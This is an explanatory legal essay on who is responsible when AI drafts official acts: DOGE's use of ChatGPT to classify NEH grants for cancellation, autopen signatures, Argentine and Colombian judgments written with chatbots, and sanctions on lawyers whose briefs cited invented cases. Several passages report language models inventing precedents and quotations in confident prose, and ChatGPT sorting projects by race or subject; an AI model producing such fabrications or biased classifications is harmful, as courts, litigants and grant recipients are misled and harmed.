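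The government responded that McDonald had made the decisions. His name on the letters was the main visible link between the terminations and the one official who might have had the power to order them, so McMahon had to examine whether he had. She found that DOGE controlled the lists, overruled McDonald, and wrote and sent the letters, and she called his name "a fig leaf". The NEH's director of research programmes had told recipients that "this was not an agency decision".

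An American agency head can usually let subordinates decide on their behalf, much as a British minister can under *Carltona*. Courts are far less willing to let an agency hand its decisions to outsiders. If NEH staff had chosen the grants with McDonald's approval, this ground would have been much weaker. The case is closer to *Bourgass*, where the prison officer who signed the form belonged to the wrong institution.

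The court found without a trial, on summary judgment, that DOGE had made the decision. One objection is that summary judgment requires that the important facts not be in genuine dispute, and McDonald had sworn that he "was the final decider". An official who gives in to pressure has arguably still made a decision, if a poor one. McMahon held that the documents contradicted McDonald's testimony too plainly for any reasonable factfinder to accept it. His email of 1 April supports her ruling, as does his inability to explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones.

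The court held that the First Amendment barred the government from canceling NEH grants it had already awarded because it disliked the views it saw in them, or because it associated them with a previous president. The government may decide what message it wants to pay for, but the court reasoned that these grants support the recipients' own expression, since recipients keep the copyright and the NEH requires them to state that their views aren't necessarily its own.

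ChatGPT's mistakes didn't matter on this ground. The judge relied on *Heffernan v City of Paterson* (2016), in which a city demoted a police officer because it wrongly believed that he was campaigning for a mayoral candidate. The Supreme Court held that he could sue because of the city's motive, even though its belief was wrong. By the same reasoning, the grantee who wrote the plastics history suffered the same wrong as someone whose book did argue for inclusion.

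The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires the government to have a very strong justification for treating people differently because of their race or religion, and a strong one for sex. DOGE used these characteristics openly. Fox agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black citizens in Louisiana in 1873, was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race". ChatGPT classified a discussion series on Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a programme in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature.

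The government denied that it had classified anyone by these characteristics. It lost, but an appeal court would have a real question to consider, because DOGE sorted projects by subject, not recipients by race or sex. A white historian, for example, could lose a grant for writing about Black history, and the First Amendment fits that situation more naturally.

The court did not decide whether the agency had acted arbitrarily and without proper reasons, which is the claim recipients would normally bring. Two Supreme Court emergency orders had made it doubtful whether a court of this kind could hear such a claim about grants. The court therefore did not hold that cancelling a grant based on a chatbot's one-line answer is unlawful in itself.

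The table applies the court's reasoning to some changed facts.

| Changed fact | Lack of authority | First Amendment | Equal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald types his own name under DOGE's list | Still unlawful | Still unlawful | Still unlawful |
| DOGE staff read every application and apply the same criteria without ChatGPT | Still unlawful | Still unlawful | Still unlawful |
| McDonald chooses the grants himself by the same criteria | Defect mostly gone | Still unlawful | Still unlawful |
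| McDonald ends one grant because the recipient misspent it, and an assistant types his name | No defect | No defect | No defect |

The third row reads "mostly" because the judge also doubted that the statute lets anyone, including the chairperson, cancel awarded grants in bulk on political grounds.

### ChatGPT's answers as the government's own

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. McMahon rejected this argument. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the test, and Fox had copied the answers word for word into the lists he used to select grants. The government could not name any case in which he had read one of ChatGPT's reasons, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

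She concluded that AI-generated classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them in its official actions. Fox had taken no steps to stop ChatGPT from relying on race, and he defended several of its answers under oath, so the ruling on this point rests on unusually strong facts.

A harder case would be an official who reads each answer and rejects one in ten. On the judge's reasoning, the answers the official accepts are still the government's, since the harm comes from using the classification. Careful review would reduce the number of bad reasons and make it clearer who decided, but the agency still could not blame the model for any that remained. This seems right, because otherwise an agency could use software to do what its staff may not do. This reasoning also spares recipients from having to show how ChatGPT reached an answer, which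 neither they nor Fox could have done.

### The rule against questioning officials

American courts do not normally ask officials how they reached a decision. The rule comes from the *Morgan* cases, four Supreme Court rulings between 1936 and 1941 in one dispute. Agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards had sued over the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture set for them.

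In the first case the agents alleged that the Secretary had made the order without hearing or reading the evidence. The court held that the order would be invalid if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and summarise the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it himself. In 1938 the court set the order aside because the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case. It added that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. By 1941 the agents had nevertheless questioned him at length under oath about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that he "should never have been subjected to this examination", any more than a judge should be.

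The first and last rulings are hard to apply together. The official who holds the power must actually make the decision, but the person affected usually can't ask whether that happened. Courts also presume that officials have done their duty. The American tax courts take the same approach to a supervisor's written approval of a penalty.

The Supreme Court has made exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), it allowed questioning of officials after a strong showing of bad faith, or where they had left no formal findings and there was no other way to review the decision. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), it used evidence from outside the agency's original file to reject the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

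The NEH judgment does not cite the *Morgan* cases, but the same problem came up early in the lawsuit. The government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, as the complete record of the decision, and none showed how the grants were chosen. In December 2025 the court ruled that the record also had to include the material DOGE staff had used. It then overruled the government's objections to questioning NEH officials and DOGE staff under oath, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government handed over about 3,700 more documents, which contained the first evidence that Fox had used ChatGPT.

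This evidence changed the result. In July 2025, before any of it was available, the same judge had held that the plaintiffs were not likely to succeed in showing that DOGE lacked authority.

The questioning was also easier to justify than in *Morgan*, where Frankfurter was protecting the way an official with the power to decide had weighed a case. The recipients were asking whether McDonald had weighed anything, and their best evidence was an email he wrote before anyone sued. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the majority looked for a mental process in the officer who handled the request, and nobody disputed which officer that was.

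ChatGPT probably made the case easier to prove, because Fox's spreadsheets preserved a written reason for each answer. If he had judged the descriptions by eye, there might have been no such record. But the recipients learned of the spreadsheets only because large associations sued and spent months fighting for documents. Other evidence disappeared. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports McDonald's testimony that he had set his Signal app messages to delete themselves after a few days. The court declined to impose sanctions for lost messages, partly because the plaintiffs had won without them.

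### The remedy and the appeal

The court declared the terminations "without legal effect" and ordered the government to rescind the letters and notify every recipient. The NEH may still end a particular grant on lawful grounds.

The court did not order any payment. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the AIDS activist Larry Kramer, had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant when his termination letter arrived. The ruling cancels the termination, but if the NEH refuses to pay the last $10,000, he might have to bring a separate claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States.

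The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) told recipients that the government still had to obey the ruling during the appeal and urged them to apply for reinstatement by 13 July. On 5 August the district court ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers later win fees from it. The lawyers had asked for 15%. The appeal was still pending in late August. In a separate appeal, ACLS is challenging the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

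The government argued in the district court that the whole dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Supreme Court's emergency orders give that argument some support. If the appeals court agrees, it may not rule on who decided to terminate the grants or review the findings about the use of McDonald's name.

### A president's signature by another hand

The NEH case can be compared with the Justice Department's 2005 opinion on the autopen, under which a president may delegate the signing of a bill but not the decision to approve it. Under the Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". The department's lawyers reasoned that when the Constitution was written, the law already treated a document as signed by a person if someone else wrote that person's name at their direction.

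President Obama relied on this in May 2011. He was in France when Congress extended parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance and security law, shortly before they expired. He approved the bill from there and had it signed by autopen in Washington.

Obama made the decision himself and left the signature to others, while McDonald supplied his name for a decision that others had made. Neither man wrote his own signature, so handwriting can't explain why only Obama's act was valid. The test that fits both cases is whether the person with the power made the decision. The *Adams* case shows that this test also applies to handwritten signatures, since the custody order was invalid even though a minister had properly signed it.

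### The dispute over Biden's autopen

Since 2025 American politicians have argued over how that test applies to Joe Biden's presidency. In March 2025 President Trump declared that Biden's pardons for members of the congressional committee that investigated the 2021 attack on the Capitol were void because they had been signed by autopen. In June he ordered an inquiry into whether Biden's aides had used the autopen to exercise presidential power themselves. In October the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reported that it considered autopen-signed executive actions void unless written records from the time showed Biden's consent, though a committee has no power to annul them. In November Trump announced that he was terminating every document Biden had signed by autopen, which he put at about 92% of the total.

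The stronger version of the Republican case accepts that an autopen signature can be valid but holds that Biden's mental decline left aides making decisions for him, and that the paperwork does not show otherwise. For one batch of pardons, late on 19 January 2025, permission to use the autopen came in an email from the chief of staff's account. Three people close to Biden, including his doctor, refused to answer the committee's questions, invoking their right not to incriminate themselves. One would also expect records to be missing if aides had acted alone, since aides keep the records.

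Biden replied in June 2025, "I made the decisions during my presidency." In July he told *The New York Times* that he had approved the clemency decisions orally and that staff had used the autopen because there were so many documents. Former aides told the committee that he had made the decisions. Neither the Constitution nor any statute requires a handwritten signature on a pardon, and a federal appeals court said in 2024 that clemency need not even be in writing.

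On the evidence made public in 2025, Biden's defenders have the better argument. Biden says he made the decisions himself, whereas McDonald wrote that the decision was someone else's. Biden's critics rely mainly on gaps in the paperwork, and courts presume that officials acted properly. A court could look further only by questioning a former president about his reasoning, which the *Morgan* cases strongly discourage.

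The dispute matters most for pardons and statutes, because a president generally can't take back a completed pardon or repeal a law. Trump can revoke Biden's executive orders regardless of who decided on them.

Biden's commutations for large groups are harder to judge. In January 2025 he shortened the sentences of nearly 2,500 people convicted of drug offences. He and his aides told the newspaper that he had approved the criteria but not each name. HMRC's officers decided in a similar way who would receive a notice to file a tax return. Unlike the person who set the criteria in the NEH case, Biden held the power himself. According to one former aide, prison officials kept sending new information about individual prisoners after Biden had approved the criteria, which led to small changes in the list, and staff did not go back to him before running the final version through the autopen. Biden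 still made the decisions if the new information only showed who met the criteria, but staff made the decision for any prisoner if they had to judge whether that person deserved release.

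## Court judgments written with AI and signed by a judge

A judge who convicts someone must give reasons, and by signing the judgment the judge adopts the reasons as well as the result. The argument about Biden's autopen is only about who decided, because a president doesn't have to explain a pardon. In October 2025 three Argentine appeal judges annulled a signed conviction because the trial judge had used a chatbot for part of the reasons. A higher court reversed their decision five months later.

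### The phrase above point IV

On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat in Esquel, a town in the Patagonian province of Chubut, and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The prosecution relied heavily on footage from neighbours' security cameras and on an expert who compared it with photographs of Payalef and his car. The defence lawyer objected to both because he had seen no formal record of how the police extracted the footage, and the expert's report had a later date than the one in the notice he had received.

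Richeri rejected both objections in point IV of the judgment. On the line above it, he had left the words "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". Payalef's lawyer did not raise this in his appeal. The judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel noticed it while checking Richeri's reasons and annulled the judgment on their own initiative (*Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025).

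The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), issued two months before the judgment, let judges use generative AI for drafts and summaries. They forbid judges to delegate decisions to it and require a trained person to review its output. They don't expressly require judges to disclose using it.

The appeal judges wrote separately, but their grounds overlap:

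- **The lawful judge.** Argentina's constitution entitles an accused person to a judge whom the law appointed before the events in question. Judge Hernán Dal Verme reasoned that a private company's software is no such judge. Judge Carina Estefanía added that Chubut's code of criminal procedure bars judges from delegating judicial work even to their own staff. Neither could show that Richeri had let the chatbot decide. Estefanía thought it probable, and Dal Verme called it a concrete risk.
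- **Traceable reasons.** Judge Martín Zacchino took the phrase apart. "Re-edited" could mean harmless polishing. "Without citations" meant that readers could not check the sources, and "copy and paste" left no way to tell how much of the text was Richeri's. Dal Verme put such reasons on a par with bare assertions, which the code does not accept as reasons.
- **Due process.** A convicted person has a right to have a higher court review the conviction, and it is hard to attack reasons of unknown origin. Dal Verme asked whether the chatbot had known about Payalef's previous convictions, and whether that had biased its answer.

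Zacchino accepted that whoever signs a decision answers for it, but held that other people must still be able to check it. People can normally infer from a signature that the signer has read the text, but here the text itself contradicted that inference. Estefanía made the same point, noting that Richeri had signed with the phrase still in place. Dal Verme considered whether the verdict Richeri had announced in court before writing his reasons could cure the defect, but it contained only the conclusion that the evidence was valid.

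Point IV also described the footage as shown at the trial, but Zacchino observed in a footnote that the prosecutors had never played it. This error looks like a better reason to doubt the judgment than the phrase, because it is in the reasons themselves. The judges gave it little weight.

The judges ordered a new trial before another judge, who could not impose a heavier sentence. The prosecutors could not show the footage they had left out of the first trial. The judges also sent the file to the Superior Tribunal, which supervises Chubut's judges, so it could investigate Richeri's use of AI.

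### The reversal in March 2026

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut set the annulment aside in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. A differently composed appeal panel now has to decide the complaints that Payalef's lawyer actually raised.

The tribunal relied on the code, which allows a court to annul a judgment only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The tribunal's own AI rules bind judges, but breaking them does not void a judgment. If no one can reconstruct how a judge wrote a ruling, that does not prove that a machine replaced the judge's reasoning. Appeal courts review the reasons a judge has expressed. The deliberation behind them is secret, and the judge who signs the ruling is responsible for the whole text.

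This is close to Justice Frankfurter's view in the *Morgan* cases that nobody should examine a judge on how they reached a decision. That view is persuasive on the question of remedy. If any trace of a chatbot made a judgment void, victims would have to go through second trials because of a sentence that did not affect the outcome.

The tribunal's treatment of the evidence is weaker. The appeal judges relied on a sentence in Richeri's published judgment, without questioning him about his thoughts, and that sentence was strong evidence that he had not read point IV carefully before signing. The tribunal insisted that human control must be "real, critical and prior" to the ruling, but in the criminal case it attached no consequence to the apparent absence of that control. It also didn't mention the false statement about the footage. The new panel can address that statement, since the defence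 has complained that the prosecutors never showed the footage.

Indian courts have looked first at the output, and in *KMG Wires* the invented precedents helped to overturn a tax order. Chubut's test could probably allow the same result, because an invented case is a defect in the expressed reasons whichever tool produced it.

Richeri was an unlikely person to make this mistake, since he had worked on the prosecutors' cybercrime team and taught courses on digital evidence, according to La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025). He remained in office and was still trying cases in September 2026, when he issued a judgment with a plain-language letter to the victim attached (Guajardo (2026), in *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso*). In November the council that disciplines judges shelved a misconduct complaint against him. According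 to Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026), that complaint concerned selling courses online, social media posts and his conduct in another case. The reversal did not resolve the appeal judges' referral over AI.

### Deciding first and consulting afterwards in Colombia

In decision T-323 of 2 August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld a judgment written with a chatbot's help. A mother had asked the courts to stop a health insurer from charging for her autistic son's therapies. The appeal judge ruled for the boy and included his questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers at the end of his judgment.

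*Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) compares this ruling with the Esquel annulment. The Constitutional Court asked the judge to explain himself, and he said he had consulted ChatGPT only after making his decision. The court accepted this and held that he had not delegated his function. It added that a decision would be invalid if no human judge had assessed the case. Judges must also treat a chatbot's answers as unverified information, not as a source of law. The court told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, and the council did so in December 2024.

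Giammalva Bonfigli objects that this test depends on the judge's own word, and that any judge can claim to have decided first. The Colombian judgment strengthens the objection, because one of the judge's questions to ChatGPT was whether courts should grant claims of this kind. A judge who had already decided might ask that to check the result, but a judge who had not yet decided would ask it too.

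Richeri would have had a reasonable defence under the Colombian test. He announced in court that the evidence was valid before he filed the written reasons, so the chatbot may only have helped him write up a decision he had already made. Nobody knows whether he had also consulted it before the verdict.

In a later Colombian case, a sexual abuse trial in Cali, the defence found a draft conviction in the court's digital file before closing arguments, with an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence. The draft showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court overturned a Cali tribunal's decision and upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial (El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*). A clerk's draft at the same stage would have raised much the same suspicion that the judge had already decided the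 case.

The three main approaches would probably treat some variations on these facts as follows.

| What the judge did | Esquel appeal judges | Chubut's Superior Tribunal | Colombia's Constitutional Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided, had a chatbot polish the wording, checked it and said so | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Decided, then pasted in a chatbot's reasons and left a telltale phrase | Void | Valid unless it harmed a party | Valid if the court believes the judge decided first |
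| Let a chatbot decide and removed every trace | Nobody finds out | Nobody finds out | Nobody finds out |

### Two American orders

The Esquel judges knew of a loose American precedent. In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. He withdrew his opinion in July after the company's lawyers pointed out that it misquoted earlier cases and misstated their outcomes. That month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted statements that were not in the record. He replaced it after the state's lawyers complained.

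Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the policy of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both wrote that the text had gone out before the usual review. Neals has since put his policy in writing, and Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft and attaches printed copies of the cited cases.

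The director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts told Grassley that a task force had issued interim guidance at the end of July 2025. The guidance advises against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI. It instructs users to verify AI output and suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Individual courts can set their own rules.

Neither judge argued that his failure to review the order meant it had never been an order, which fits Justice Kerr's remark about court orders in *Pintarich*. Both orders were corrected quickly because each was opposed by a party with good lawyers and a reason to check every quotation.

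### Is a chatbot different from a law clerk?

Judges relied on other people's drafts long before chatbots. Law clerks at the US Supreme Court write drafts that the justices edit, and court staff in Latin America do similar work. Giammalva Bonfigli points out that nobody seriously thinks this violates the right to a lawful judge. He argues that judicial authorship is already an institutional fiction, so what matters is whether the judge critically reviewed the draft and whether anyone can verify that.

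Some philosophers of law argue that a clerk understands the case, while a language model only produces plausible text. Giammalva Bonfigli answers that the law doesn't require the drafter to understand the case, as long as the person who signs does.

A more practical reply is that clerks are people whom the court appoints, binds to confidentiality, and can question and discipline. They also work from the whole file. Giammalva Bonfigli accepts that these safeguards together matter because they make it possible to check what happened. But he doesn't think they guarantee much, since an overworked judge can sign dozens of a clerk's drafts unread. He concludes that courts should build comparable safeguards for AI instead of banning it.

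The American cases support both sides. Neals and Wingate could find out what had gone wrong because a person had used the tool and could tell them. Richeri, according to Zacchino, had no subordinate staff, and the judgment did not record what he had asked the chatbot. But the AI text got into the American orders through a clerk and an intern.

A judge learns over months what a particular clerk gets wrong, and a clerk who can't find a precedent will usually say so. A language model may instead invent one and present it in the same confident prose as the rest of the draft. The judge therefore has to check a model's draft more closely than a clerk's, even though the model was meant to save time.

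Checking is easier when the software has a narrow task. In the neighbouring province of Río Negro, a tool built by the courts' IT department prepared 3,461 of the 4,373 rulings (79%) that the administrative courts issued in the first half of 2026 (BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026)). Most were orders to collect unpaid taxes. The tool verifies the debtor's details and the amount, checks for bankruptcy or inheritance proceedings, and prepares a ruling for the judge to sign. Processing a file now takes about three minutes instead of about an hour, which would have saved nearly 3,300 hours over the six months.

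Fixed rules could do every task on that list, although the courts call the tool AI, so a judge can know in advance what it has checked. Point IV, however, answered two legal objections, and Richeri could not have used a list of checks to decide whether the answer was good.

### Disclosure as a new formality

Rules on AI in courts are multiplying. In October 2026 the highest court of La Pampa, another Argentine province, required judges and officials to verify AI output and to identify documents prepared with its help (El Diario de La Pampa, *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). The courts of the city of Buenos Aires require staff to document their use of AI. Spain's Instruction 2/2026 covers which systems judges may use and for what (Delgado Martín, *Resumen de la Instrucción 2/2026*, 2026). Specialists warn that Argentine courts are struggling to put such rules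 into practice (Dergarabedian, *La IA llega a los tribunales argentinos sin reglas claras de auditoría*, 2026).

Disclosing the use of AI serves some of the purposes that Fuller found in older formalities. It gives the losing party evidence of where to look for errors, and it may make a judge pause before pasting in AI text. In Colombia, disclosure let the parties see what ChatGPT had written, and the Constitutional Court could examine the question only because of that disclosure.

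A disclosure rule also has the weaknesses of older formalities. If the courts of Río Negro put the same notice on four rulings out of five, readers would soon pay it no more attention than the letters "L.S." on an American contract. Unless the rule distinguishes a chatbot that corrects spelling from one that answers a defence objection, judges will either disclose everything or decide for themselves what counts. The rule also burdens honest judges most. The Colombian judge's judgment came before the country's Constitutional Court because he was open about using AI, while a judge who deletes the telltale phrase risks very little.

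If a judge does not disclose using AI, a reasonable middle course would be for the appeal court to stop giving the judge the benefit of the doubt on the affected passage. In Payalef's case, this would have meant comparing point IV with the trial record line by line, which would have exposed the error about the footage. Voiding the judgment would turn appeals into disputes about drafting tools, and the Superior Tribunal's ruling bars it in Chubut unless the nondisclosure caused harm. Without any consequence, compliance would depend on the judge's conscience.

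Giammalva Bonfigli proposes that judges keep a record of the AI tool, their questions and its answers, check the content, remove personal data before consulting an outside service, tell the parties, and declare that they adopt the text as their own reasoning. The record is the most valuable part because it exists whether or not the judge makes a careless mistake. But it conflicts with the Superior Tribunal's view that a judge need not account for the materials behind a decision. A court could reduce the conflict by sealing the record and letting only a disciplinary body open it, after someone has pointed to a specific error.

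The declaration adds the least, because a judge who signs a judgment already adopts it. Richeri could have signed the declaration in June 2025 without reading point IV any more carefully.

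## Court filings and police reports drafted by AI and signed by a person

A judge who signs a judgment adopts its reasons, but no rule specifies how much checking the signature represents. By contrast, a rule lists what American lawyers certify when they present a paper to a federal court, and courts now apply it to briefs written partly by chatbots. Police officers also sign reports that AI has drafted, and two American states have recently defined what that signature means.

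### What a lawyer's signature certifies

*Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs papers in civil cases in the federal trial courts. It works in this order:

1. At least one lawyer in the case must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in their own name. People without a lawyer sign for themselves.
2. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. The signer also certifies that its factual claims and denials have support in the evidence, or probably will after investigation.
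3. The certificate covers what the signer knows and believes after a reasonable inquiry. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a lawyer with one afternoon to stop an eviction may do less than a lawyer with a month. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, however, and few emergencies would excuse leaving that out.
4. If nobody signed the paper, the court must strike it unless the lawyer or party signs promptly after someone points out the omission.
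5. If the certificate was false, the court may impose a sanction after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the paper.

A missing signature is therefore the easiest defect to repair, but someone who signs a filing that cites an invented case can lose money or the right to practise in that court. The rules also treat a filing as signed if it is made through a lawyer's own electronic account, with the lawyer's authority and name on it. This settles the question that divided the Indian courts over the tax portal.

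### From the signer to the firm

Under an earlier version of Rule 11, in force from 1983, sanctions were compulsory and a signature certified that the signer had read the paper. The U.S. Supreme Court considered who had to pay such sanctions in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore had signed papers claiming that his client's signatures on some film-script documents were forged. The trial judge found that LeFlore had not investigated the claim properly and imposed $100,000 in sanctions, half on LeFlore and half on his firm, although the rule mentioned only "the person who signed".

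The Supreme Court held that only LeFlore could be sanctioned, even though he had signed on the firm's behalf. Justice Scalia wrote that a signer can't leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing he represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". Justice Marshall, dissenting, agreed that one person should be answerable but saw no reason to exempt the firm, since a firm that might have to pay would supervise its lawyers better.

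Marshall's view prevailed four years later, when the 1993 version of the rule made a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances were exceptional. That version also made sanctions optional and added the 21-day period. The 1983 rule had caused so much litigation of its own that, according to the New York City Bar (2023), the committee responsible for it was already considering changes by 1989.

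Generative AI strengthens Marshall's argument, since the firm usually chooses the software, sets the deadlines and decides whether to pay someone to check citations. Courts still differ on how much a firm's precautions should count. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware state case, a lawyer used AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). The court did not sanction the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

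### Two appeal courts in 2026

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief without reading the cases it cited, six of which did not exist. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

The same division of labour appears in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case from California. Unlicensed law school graduates wrote the legal arguments for a small immigration firm. Mike Sethi signed the briefs, and he and his colleague William Rounds later admitted that they did "not normally vet citations". The opening brief cited two cases that did not exist, and the government's lawyers did not notice.

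When Rounds noticed the invented cases, Sethi told the court that they were typing errors and proposed two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the argument. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

The judges said that the rules are broken "at the point of signing and filing", whoever or whatever wrote the draft, and stressed that they were not punishing the use of AI. Guidance attached to the court's rules already treated a signature as an attestation that the signer had reviewed the filing. The firm's ban on AI made no difference. The judges fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the court for six months (ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*). They said the penalty might have been lighter if the two had admitted the cause when they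 asked to correct the brief.

The clients won their appeal. The court had granted their petition the previous November, before it disciplined their lawyers, so the false certificate did not invalidate the filing it was attached to.

In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit imposed heavier penalties on two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Their briefs contained more than two dozen invented citations or misstatements. When the court ordered them to say who had written the briefs and whether they had used AI, the lawyers replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it instead of a judge.

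The judges answered that they had drafted the order themselves and that the clerk signed it by ordinary practice. Someone other than the author had apparently supplied the signature on each document. The order was valid because the judges had the power to make it and had done so, but the briefs were improper because the people who signed them had not done the checking that signing required. The court was also concerned that ghostwritten briefs let the true author escape responsibility.

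Each lawyer had to pay $15,000, and together they had to cover the city's legal fees and twice its costs. The court never found that they had used AI. It thought the fines in earlier cases "have plainly been inadequate" because similar filings kept arriving.

### How far penalties vary

Penalties rose unevenly between 2025 and 2026. A federal court in Wyoming fined three lawyers a total of $5,000 in February 2025, and a California appeal court fined one lawyer $10,000 that September for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were invented. Other judges have preferred to remove lawyers rather than fine them. In June 2026 both sides in a Mississippi fee dispute filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years (Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*).

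In the autumn a Massachusetts federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000 (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). A New York judge had already ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Ending a case hurts the client most, and the client usually can't tell a real citation from an invented one.

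In November a Delaware federal judge found three lawyers at fault but fined only two, $3,000 each. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Sparing the local lawyer was lenient if a signature means personal review, but it rewarded the honesty that was missing in *LNU*.

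England has no direct equivalent of Rule 11, and its courts rely on lawyers' professional duties. In *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. She denied using AI, but the judges did not accept her explanation. The other was a claim for about £90 million in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it.

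The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It decided against contempt proceedings, although it thought the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify them. It warned that future offenders could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. It also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked. In November 2026 a post on *The Cedar Lounge Revolution* quoted a *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer.

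### Only a person may sign a patent paper

The US Patent and Trademark Office controls the act of signing more tightly than the courts do. Patent lawyers can sign electronically by typing their name between two forward slashes, as in /Maria Lopez/, but they must type it themselves. A secretary can't do it for them, and the office confirmed in April 2024 guidance that an AI system can't either. AI systems also can't hold an account for filing documents. Anyone who presents a paper to the office makes a certification much like the one in Rule 11.

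The patent rule is stricter than the law on the President's autopen, which lets someone else apply the President's signature once the President has decided. It would stop an AI agent from drafting, signing and filing an application overnight, but Sethi could have satisfied it by typing his name between slashes without opening a single case.

### Have sanctions reduced invented citations?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

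The number of new decisions has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first weeks of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. But the latest counts will probably grow, because some decisions are added late. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, and Charlotin must have added about 230 of those since the December count. Judges also rule months after a filing, so even a real fall in decisions would reflect what lawyers did earlier.

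Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, but the evidence on that is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a finding that citation errors did not fall steadily across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best model of mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so this is weak evidence about the models lawyers have used for most of 2026.

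The evidence that sanctions work is weaker still. Rodriguez (2026), a law professor in Brooklyn, notes that lawyers' use of fictitious material rose alarmingly after *Mata*, which was supposed to deter it. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counts at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases in the same quarter. If those figures are roughly right, the average penalty was well under $1,000 per case, even with a record penalty in Oregon included. A lawyer could rationally take that risk to save an hour of checking on every brief.

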